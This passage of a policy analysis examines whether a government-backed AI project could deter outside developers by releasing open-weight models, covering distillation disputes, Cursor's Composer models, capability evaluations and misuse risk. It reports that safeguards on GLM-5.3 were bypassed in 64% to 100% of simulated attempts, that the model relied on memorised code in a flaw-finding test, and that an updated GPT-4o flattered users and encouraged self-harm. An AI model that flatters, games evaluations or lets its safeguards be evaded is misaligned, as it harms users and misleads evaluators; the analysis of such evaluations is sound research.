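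Relations had not improved by early December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of selling to China, lost his job in November and returned after 11 days. The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, urged Beijing to "remain vigilant" despite his return. On 1 December, Huang acknowledged to US lawmakers that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, reversing years of denials, according to The Straits Times' *‘We love you, Jensen’*. His admission is unlikely to make Congress more willing to allow further sales.

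Chips are an imperfect test of the strategy. Nvidia charged for them, the US rationed them, and Lutnick had announced that the purpose was to create dependence, so a project that gave its models to everyone might meet less suspicion. But Chinese manufacturers could not yet match the H200, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek already make models close to the frontier. If Beijing limits imports of chips that China can't make, it has even less reason to rely on a foreign model that China can nearly equal.

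Cutting off computing power seems to have had a faster effect than offering it. Rented overseas data centres and smuggled Nvidia chips supplied nearly half of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Since 19 November, the US has required licences for many of those overseas rentals. The newspaper reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) may delay its planned November release of GLM-5.5 until 2027, and that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for computing capacity in Indonesia. It also warns that the rules could push customers towards Huawei, China's main chip designer.

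A government can replace an outside developer's lost revenue with subsidies, but it can't quickly replace chips that nobody will sell. Hardware limits can therefore slow outside developers even when free models don't deter them.

### Which governments might accept a free model

The governments most likely to accept a free model are those with little prospect of reaching the frontier. The Tony Blair Institute argues that for these "middle powers", building a national model from scratch is often an inefficient use of resources, because the model quickly falls behind and most of the value comes from using AI rather than owning it. It recommends public programmes that help people adapt and run open models. A joint project would want governments to follow this advice, but the project's lead would barely change if they did, as with AI Singapore's switch to foreign base models.

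The institute considers open models only a partial answer to dependence. A country that adopts one may end up relying on the cloud services, chips and standards that come with it. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. The institute therefore advises governments not to tie themselves to a single model, company or country. That advice would also apply to a joint project that offered the only serious free model.

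European advocates of domestic models care more about who makes them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It wants public bodies to buy more from European open-weight developers such as Mistral. It opposes requiring them to do so in every case, since closed models will remain better for many jobs, and it hopes to avoid direct subsidies.

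Public purchases can have the same effect as a subsidy, though. In the base example, a lasting income of a little over $11 million a month for 18 months was enough to make the release date irrelevant. Guaranteeing that income would cost public bodies about $133 million a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the roughly €2 trillion that EU public bodies spend on purchases each year. Even if training cost $3 billion, the guarantee would cost about $2 billion a year, or 0.1% of that spending.

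The EU therefore probably has enough money to keep funding its own AI, if its members agree to spend it. But the centre estimates that the EU has only 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% for the US, and that Mistral's models trail leading American and Chinese systems by 6 to 12 months. A subsidised developer that far behind might survive indefinitely without shortening the project's lead.

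Governments could also share the cost. If ten of them split a $200 million training run evenly, each would pay $20 million, and governments unwilling to pay the full amount for independence might keep funding a shared model. The essay on mid-sized economies proposes this kind of partnership. Members would train a model together, which is the expensive part, and then run it separately at home. According to the essay, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. But many of them presumably work for American companies now and would have to be persuaded to leave.

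A similar effort is already under way outside government. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April. Its participants plan to train a shared open base model without handing over their data, then build "sovereign" versions that they control. Representatives of the largest contributors will sit on its board. Tapestry was still defining its architecture when it launched, so it isn't evidence that the approach works. But it does show that, besides free weights, these organisations want a say in how the base model is made and control over what they build on it.

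A free model from a joint project could weaken support for partnerships among governments that want their own AI, because members could get a good base model without paying. It could also strengthen support if members did not want to depend on the governments that owned the project, because a dominant free model would make them dependent on those governments.

### Assurances that might make a difference

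A joint project could try to reduce the value of independence by promising not to misuse its position. The simplest promise is a permanent licence, which would let anyone use the published weights for any lawful purpose and bar the project from charging for them later. This would address the Commission's old worry about future fees, and the project would give up little because it can't recall the weights.

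A licence for today's model doesn't guarantee access to later ones. To replace a national programme, the project would have to promise a series of releases, perhaps each within a fixed number of months. Governments couldn't count on those releases if the project could withhold models that failed its safety tests, but if it had to publish them anyway, the tests couldn't stop a release. The project could promise hosted access whenever it withheld the weights, but governments would then have to trust a service that it could switch off.

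A vote in the project would give governments some protection against it stopping or delaying its releases. Under Intelsat's first agreements, the US held 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for the most important decisions, so at least some European members had to agree. A joint AI project could require similar support to stop or delay a release, which would protect small members better than requiring a large majority to publish. However, a minority could then force the release of a model that most members considered dangerous, unless safety decisions were exempt. An exemption broad enough to be useful would again leave governments unsure whether releases would continue.

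Votes help only the governments that the project admits. The outside developers closest to the frontier are mostly Chinese, and a project led by the US and its allies may not want China as a member. If China joined with a real share of control, its developers would no longer be outsiders, and the project would have less need to crowd anyone out.

Publishing the training methods along with the weights might reassure governments most. They could then inspect how the model was made, look for hidden behaviour, and rebuild it if the project collapsed or turned hostile. Intelsat's members had a comparable assurance because they had free access to technical data. A government with this knowledge, enough computing power and a small expert staff might be content to keep the ability to train a model without actually training one.

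But developers who had no intention of stopping could use the same methods. If the methods halved the cost of training in the base example, the project would have to publish four months sooner to deter the private outsider, and the governments it meant to reassure might keep funding their own AI anyway.

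## Would the released models help outsiders catch up?

Publishing training methods would help an outsider build its next model, and releasing weights can help too. A release meant to reduce the outsider's revenue may therefore also reduce its training cost *C* and its lag *m*, which would make the outsider harder to deter.

### What an outsider can take from a release

An outsider can use a published model as a base for further training, which saves most of the cost of pretraining. It can also distil the model by training another one on its answers. The outsider's researchers can use the model to test a training idea cheaply before a large run, or to write code. The release is also evidence about which methods work. Anyone with the weights can see the model's architecture, meaning its size and how its parts connect, and copy a design that has already succeeded instead of paying for failed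 experiments.

A model's weights do not show how it was trained. James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, argues that people who download a model still can't see what data went into it or why it behaves as it does. He wants developers to release the training data (or an account of it that others can audit), the code and the tools, so that researchers can reproduce and challenge the work. A competitor could use the same material to repeat the training run and then scale it up.

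| What the project publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, train it further, distil from it and study its architecture |
| Weights and a description of the methods | Also apply the methods to its own next model |
| Weights, methods, data and code | Also repeat the whole training run, change it and make it larger |

A base model loses value as it ages, but a method may not. If the project had found a way to halve the cost of training, an outsider could still use it on a new model two years after the project first did. The method would be worthless to the outsider only if the outsider had already found something as good.

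### Starting from another company's model

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's Llama and its architecture. By September 2025, 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. Nobody has measured how much Llama contributed to this. A crowding-out strategy would require outside developers to keep relying on the released models, but starting from an American model evidently did not commit China's developers to using one permanently.

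The best-documented recent case is Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool. In March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process. Cursor's research team compared possible base models on coding knowledge and running speed, chose Kimi K2.5, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good solutions.

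The table gives scores out of 100 from Cursor's own test runs, with Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2.5 in brackets.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 66.5 |

The large gain on CursorBench probably overstates the general improvement, because Cursor made the test from its own engineers' work and trained the model inside the same software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears if Moonshot's figure is right. The gain on Terminal-Bench is at least 11 points either way. Artificial Analysis's independent index of coding agents also supports Cursor's claim to have caught up in programming. It ranked the next version, Composer 2.5, third, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

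One of Cursor's vice-presidents also gave some idea of how much computing the free base saved, saying that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2.5 used the same base, but Cursor's share of the computing rose to 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If Cursor calculated both shares the same way, its own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's base for Composer 2 and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

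The base therefore saved the same amount of computing each time, but this was a shrinking share of the total. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, Kimi K2.5's computing would equal about 1.5% of the new run's. A free base can save a large part of the computing needed for a modest model, but almost none of what a frontier model needs.

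Computing shares leave out Moonshot's failed experiments, salaries and time. The time saved may have mattered more to Cursor than the computing saved. The investor Tunguz notes that Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old when Cursor launched Composer 2 to more than a million daily users.

Cursor's decision to train from scratch is a problem for the crowding-out strategy, which depends on outsiders continuing to build on the free model once they adopt it. Character.AI and 01.AI did that after giving up their own pretraining. Cursor instead used a free model to develop a product and a training team, then started pretraining. It also needed a partner with an enormous data centre, so few companies could do the same. But a joint project would have to expect some of its users to become competitors eventually.

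### The effect on the break-even lag

In the base example, the outsider trails by four months, spends $200 million on training and earns $25 million a month, so its break-even lag is 12 months. Suppose that the project's release halves the training cost to $100 million and cuts the outsider's lag to three months. The break-even lag becomes

*L*\* = 3 + 100/25 = 7 months.

The project would have to publish five months sooner to deter the same outsider. Four of those months come from the lower cost and one from the shorter lag. The next table also shows what would happen if the release cut the outsider's cost by the same percentages that Kimi K2.5 cut Cursor's.

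| Saving from the release | Training cost | Outsider's lag | Break-even lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 4 months | 12 months |
| 15% of cost, as for Composer 2.5 | $170 million | 4 months | 10.8 months |
| 25% of cost, as for Composer 2 | $150 million | 4 months | 10 months |
| Half of cost | $100 million | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half of cost and one month | $100 million | 3 months | 7 months |

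Publishing sooner also gives outsiders a newer and more useful model. Suppose an immediate release would save the outsider $100 million, and the saving falls by $5 million for each month the project waits. The outsider then breaks even when 25(*L* − 4) = 100 + 5*L*, at a lag of 10 months. Publishing sooner than that still deters it, because each month earlier costs the outsider $25 million in revenue and saves it only $5 million. If the saving fell by more than $25 million for each month of delay, publishing sooner would help the outsider more than it hurt.

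### Training on a model's answers

Distillation can help at several stages of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write training examples, set out its reasoning step by step for the weaker model to imitate, remove errors from a dataset, and grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for hard tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether rewritten software has kept all its features.

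Developers routinely distil their own models. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. An outsider could do the same with a joint project's released model, adding its abilities to a different developer's base model.

The 2026 disputes concern distillation without the owner's permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, mainly to copy their skill at reasoning, programming and using tools. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The article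 adds that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's data without permission. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation after the release of Kimi K3. OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

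By September, US security agencies were making the accusations too. Three of them named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to MeriTalk, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). On 30 September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot had previously denied developing its models this way. A later report that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also trained on GPT-6 Astra relies on anonymous sources, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

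Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how much the Chinese companies gained. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the exchanges Anthropic found contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used when it trained R1 to imitate good examples. But an equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's figure, and the split was far from equal. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek collected roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. The estimate therefore suggests that distillation from Claude could have been very important for MiniMax, but it gives much less reason to think it was important for DeepSeek.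 Either company may also have distilled in ways that Anthropic did not detect.

CNAS acknowledges that a proper measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It also points out that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision by Chinese developers to concentrate on useful skills. Its remaining argument is that competent companies would not go to this much trouble if distillation didn't help them. That is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but a joint project couldn't use it to estimate how many months distillation would save an outsider.

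Published weights would make distillation easier because the defences used for hosted models don't work on a model that the outsider runs itself. The owner of a hosted model can hide the model's reasoning, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic said that early evidence showed its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, though sources told reporters that Chinese developers had then turned to OpenAI instead. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also share information about suspected distillers, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*.

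To distill from a released model, the outsider would have to supply its own computing power, whereas a hosted model runs on its owner's chips. This is unlikely to be a big obstacle. At $2.50 per million tokens, the price Cursor charges for Composer 2.5's answers, 400 billion tokens would cost $1 million, or 0.5% of the training cost in the base example.

### Testing ideas and copying methods

An open model is also useful for experiments. Before training its trillion-parameter model, Cursor wanted to know whether more pretraining on code would improve the results of reinforcement learning. It gave copies of a much smaller open model from Alibaba's Qwen family three different amounts of extra pretraining, then put them through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards later. A company without an open model to start from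 would have had to pretrain one before running the test.

Methods can pass through several companies in this way. Meinhardt and colleagues credit DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 with an especially effective form of "mixture of experts", a design that makes a model cheaper to train and run by using only part of it for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses a mixture of experts, activating 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters at a time, and an attention technique that DeepSeek developed. Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further using a communication library that DeepSeek had published. Neither Kimi's developer nor Cursor had to buy a licence or hire DeepSeek's staff to use these methods.

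A joint project could limit this kind of help by keeping its methods private and building its public models from well-known components, as OpenAI reportedly did with gpt-oss. Governments would then lose the reassurance that published methods might give them.

### How much an older release would add

An outsider close to the frontier would often have little use for an older release. If it trails the project by four months and the project publishes its models after 12, the outsider's newest model is eight months ahead of the free one, so it has no reason to build on the release. The worked example's saving of half the training cost is therefore too high for weights published after a long lag. That saving is more plausible if the project also publishes a method the outsider hasn't discovered.

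Only outsiders that trail by more than the release lag would gain a better base. In the earlier example, outsiders are 6, 9 and 15 months behind. If the project published its models after eight months, the two weaker companies would benefit, but the project's lead would still be six months unless one of them overtook the strongest outsider. Cursor's results suggest that this is possible in a single skill such as programming, though it would be harder across all skills.

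Developers also seem to prefer recent models, both as bases and as sources of training data. When Cursor launched Composer 2, its base model, Kimi K2.5, was eight weeks old, which Tunguz contrasts with OpenAI's eight-month-old gpt-oss. But Cursor may have chosen Kimi K2.5 for its size, since it is several times larger. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders who can get answers from the newest hosted models will have little interest in those of a year-old free one. Better defences against distillation at the American companies would therefore make the project's releases more valuable to outsiders.

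Outsiders can also build on each other's open models. In the April 2026 example, a model released six months late would have been about as good as Kimi K2.6, so it would have given other developers almost nothing new to build on and taken few customers from them. The technical help and the commercial pressure both depend on how much better the release is than the best model already available for free, so the project can't easily have one without the other. A model released after three months would seriously threaten an outsider that is six months behind, but it would also give that outsider a better base than any it has.

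If outsiders published their work on the project's models, the project could also gain the kind of knowledge that Jamison and Yu think companies get from openness. But Cursor did not name its base model until users identified it, and an outsider trying to catch up would have good reason to be just as secretive.

### Models that are deliberately weak at AI research

Plan A, the proposed US–China agreement, would require publicly released models to be bad at AI research. If this worked, it would stop outsiders from using a released model as a research assistant, which could become the most valuable use as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Outsiders could still use the model as a base for their own models, distill its other skills or study its design.

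An outsider could also train the missing skill back in. Cursor greatly improved Kimi K2.5's programming with further training that took about three times as much computing as training the base model, though Kimi K2.5 had not been made deliberately weak at programming. Weakness at AI research would therefore add an expense that might stop a small company, but a developer near the frontier could afford it or use a different model.

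The project would also find it hard to make a model bad at AI research without making it bad at other things. Much of AI research is programming, data analysis and running experiments, and programming is one of the skills that customers pay the most for. A model too weak at programming to help an AI laboratory would win few customers from Anthropic or Cursor. The project could instead remove narrower knowledge, such as how to organise a large training run, but an outsider that could threaten its lead would already know that.

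The rule would achieve more if outsiders had no other strong AI assistants. At present they can use their own models and any hosted American models they can access. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS. Plan A's ban on further advanced open-weight models would remove some of these alternatives, but they would remain if a joint project turned to crowding out because it could not enforce a ban.

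A simpler option is to publish a smaller model distilled from the project's best one. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which sells an image generator and has published smaller versions of it. Outsiders would get a weaker base to build on and could not study the large model's architecture. The small model would still be useful to people who want to run a model on their own computers. But outsiders could distil from it, and it would put little pressure on developers that sell the most capable models.

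## Which dangerous capabilities would the releases spread?

A published model would also reach people who have no interest in building AI, including criminals and hostile governments. Before each release, the joint project would have to judge what the most dangerous of them could do with the model. This would be easier for older models. But a model good enough to take customers from outside developers would probably be good at some harmful tasks too.

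### Why the project could not correct a mistake

The owner of a hosted model can fix it after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not recall those copies.

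Publishing the weights also means that the owner can no longer supervise how the model is used and that users can remove its safeguards. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared. A licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce. For example, *Beyond the Binary* notes that Chinese military users allegedly adopted Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

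Some benefits of open models depend on the same permanence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an open model gives its users a dependable base that no supplier can change or withdraw. A government afraid of losing access would want this from a joint project, but the project could not offer it and also keep the power to undo a bad release.

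### What safety tests can establish

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models, because it did not adjust its setup to get the most out of them. People who download a model can keep trying to get more out of it for years, with tools that did not exist when it was tested.

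Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, an open model that Z.ai released in August 2026, to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Those successes are weaker evidence of how well the model would find flaws in private code that was not in its training data.

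Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The delay does not seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that attackers could get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Irregular's independent test also suggests that the safeguards are weak, since GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 attack scenarios.

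A joint project that published older models could take longer before release than Z.ai did. If it waited 12 months, its members could use the model under supervision for most of a year before anyone downloaded it. Casper and colleagues favour staged releases partly because they let developers notice unexpected uses and change their plans. However, supervised use shows what people attempt while the safeguards are working, not what they could achieve without them.

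Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tried to measure which dangerous capabilities the release would spread. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, then compared it with other models. The resulting model did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was available.

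A joint project could copy this method, since it tests what a determined user could make of the model. The results still depend on how hard the testers try, and a hostile government could later spend more than they did. Petropoulos and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged the results under its own framework, without external oversight. Members of a joint project could check one another's judgements, but they might all want the release to go ahead.

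### Biology in tests and in the laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, on written biology tests, AI models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, trailed leading closed models by only a few months on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the hazardous tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

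*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, is the most direct evidence on whether this helps an untrained person in a laboratory. In mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

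About 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) completed the central workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (five people). These are too few to show much about whether AI helps people finish the whole process. The results for the separate tasks were more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

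The trial therefore makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but a modest one is still plausible. Its results also apply only to models from mid-2025. A project with an 18-month release lag would be releasing models from about then in December 2026, so the results are fairly reassuring for that lag. They are much weaker evidence about models released after three or six months, or about what trained biologists could do.

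### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after filtering documents related to biological threats out of the data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, were more than ten times easier to overcome.

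Filtering also required little computing, less than 1% of what was used to train the model, but Casper and colleagues report that the filter discarded many harmless documents. They also report that OpenAI's version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, so whether filtering works may depend on details of the method that developers often don't publish. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and no one knows whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

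The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering might therefore frustrate a novice who doesn't know what to look for, but it would do less to stop a biologist who already has the relevant papers.

Hacking is a harder case, because attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Filtering seems to work best when developers can leave out a whole field of science, but a model that knew nothing about software security would be a poor programming tool.

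Filtering also fits badly with the plan to publish older models. A joint project would probably want its frontier models to contain knowledge of pathogens and cyberattacks, because its members would use the models for defence. It could not remove that knowledge cleanly a year later, so it would have to pay to pretrain a separate model for the public.

### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

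The evidence on hacking is more recent than that on biology, and several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the two leading Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

AISI used two kinds of test. In one, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from ones suited to technically competent beginners to ones suited to specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

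AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on this test. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

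The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, but that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The open model was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. This is worrying for a project that might use a general index to decide when a model is old enough to publish.

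AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the sudden improvement in closed models that began in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided some evidence soon afterwards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of writing attack code for browser flaws, it did not reach the most severe outcome in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

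GLM-5.3 then did much better at that kind of attack. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind April's jump, did so in 56 (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference is too small to matter. Epoch AI's independent estimate, which also concerns GLM-5.3, suggests a longer lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

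| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | Completing the same attack at least once | Mythos Preview | About 3 months | UK AISI and CAISI |
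| GLM-5.3 | Attack code for browser flaws | Mythos Preview | Under 5 months | Kumari |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of many cyber tests | Frontier at the time | 6–7 months | Barry |

The shortest gap in the table is the least reliable, because it rests on a single success. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but the simulation, "The Last Ones", has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

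### What a release would add

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it enables beyond what people can already do with available models and tools, so even a dangerous model can add little risk. OpenAI used this standard when it decided that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models. The standard is sensible within limits, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is free to download.

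The releases should be compared with other downloadable models, because the owner of an equally capable hosted model can still monitor its use. Cost matters too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the project published a model as capable as GLM-5.2 and as cheap to run as V4-Pro, it would add danger without adding any new ability, because an attacker could make nearly 40 attempts for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

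The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a similar price difference. In simulated attacks by the testing company Vals, an attack cost $2 to $3 with an open DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with a closed OpenAI one. The open model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model. These are second-hand figures from two tests, so they are weaker evidence than AISI's.

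Petropoulos and colleagues call the comparison with existing models a moving target. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. Suppose five developers in turn each release an open model two points better than the last on Epoch's index, and each considers two points negligible. No single release would look dangerous, but together they would improve the best open model by ten points, or about eight months of frontier progress at 15 points a year.

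To win many customers from outsiders, a joint project would have to publish a better model before they did, which would add marginal risk. A release that only matched models outsiders had already published would add little danger but win few customers. In the April 2026 example, a model released three months late would have been four points better than Kimi K2.6. At that rate of progress, the release would have put some abilities on the internet about three months before an open competitor did.

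Successfully crowding out outside developers would make this problem worse. In the earlier example, three open-weight outsiders trail by 6, 9 and 15 months. If the project publishes its models after six months, its releases at first add almost nothing to what the closest outsider gives away. If the two closest outsiders give up, the next-best free model trails by 15 months, and each of the project's releases puts a capability on the internet nine months before anyone else would.

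### The time defenders need

Defenders can sometimes prepare for a capability before it spreads. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) called the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments should use this time to strengthen their defences, because advanced capabilities would become cheaper to reproduce and attempts to stop them from spreading would fail.

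Let *A* be the number of months defenders need between when a capability first appears and when anyone can download it for free. The time they get is the shorter of the two lags, *L* and *m*. If *A* is nine months and the outsider trails the project by six months, defenders are three months short even if the project publishes nothing. If the project publishes after four months, they are five months short.

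Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start by letting them use Mythos Preview without releasing it generally. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but they had less than five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. After a vulnerability is found, the software's maintainers still have to fix it and its users have to install the update.

Nobody has measured *A*, and it must vary between organisations and between threats. After AISI's latest tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to install security fixes within hours, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. A well-run company could prepare to install fixes that quickly in a matter of weeks, but replacing old equipment in a hospital could take years. In biology, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest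 stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would probably need new rules in many countries to work.

A release could also help defenders who have no access to restricted models. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards but accept that its abilities can help people secure their own systems. A small company could use a free model to check its software without sending the code to anyone. But attackers would get the same model on the same day, and defenders need time to fix what they find. Giving defenders hosted access first would provide most of this benefit and preserve their head start.

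### A calendar for two capabilities

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. The table shows when a project that reached these capabilities on the same dates would have openly released the models under different release lags.

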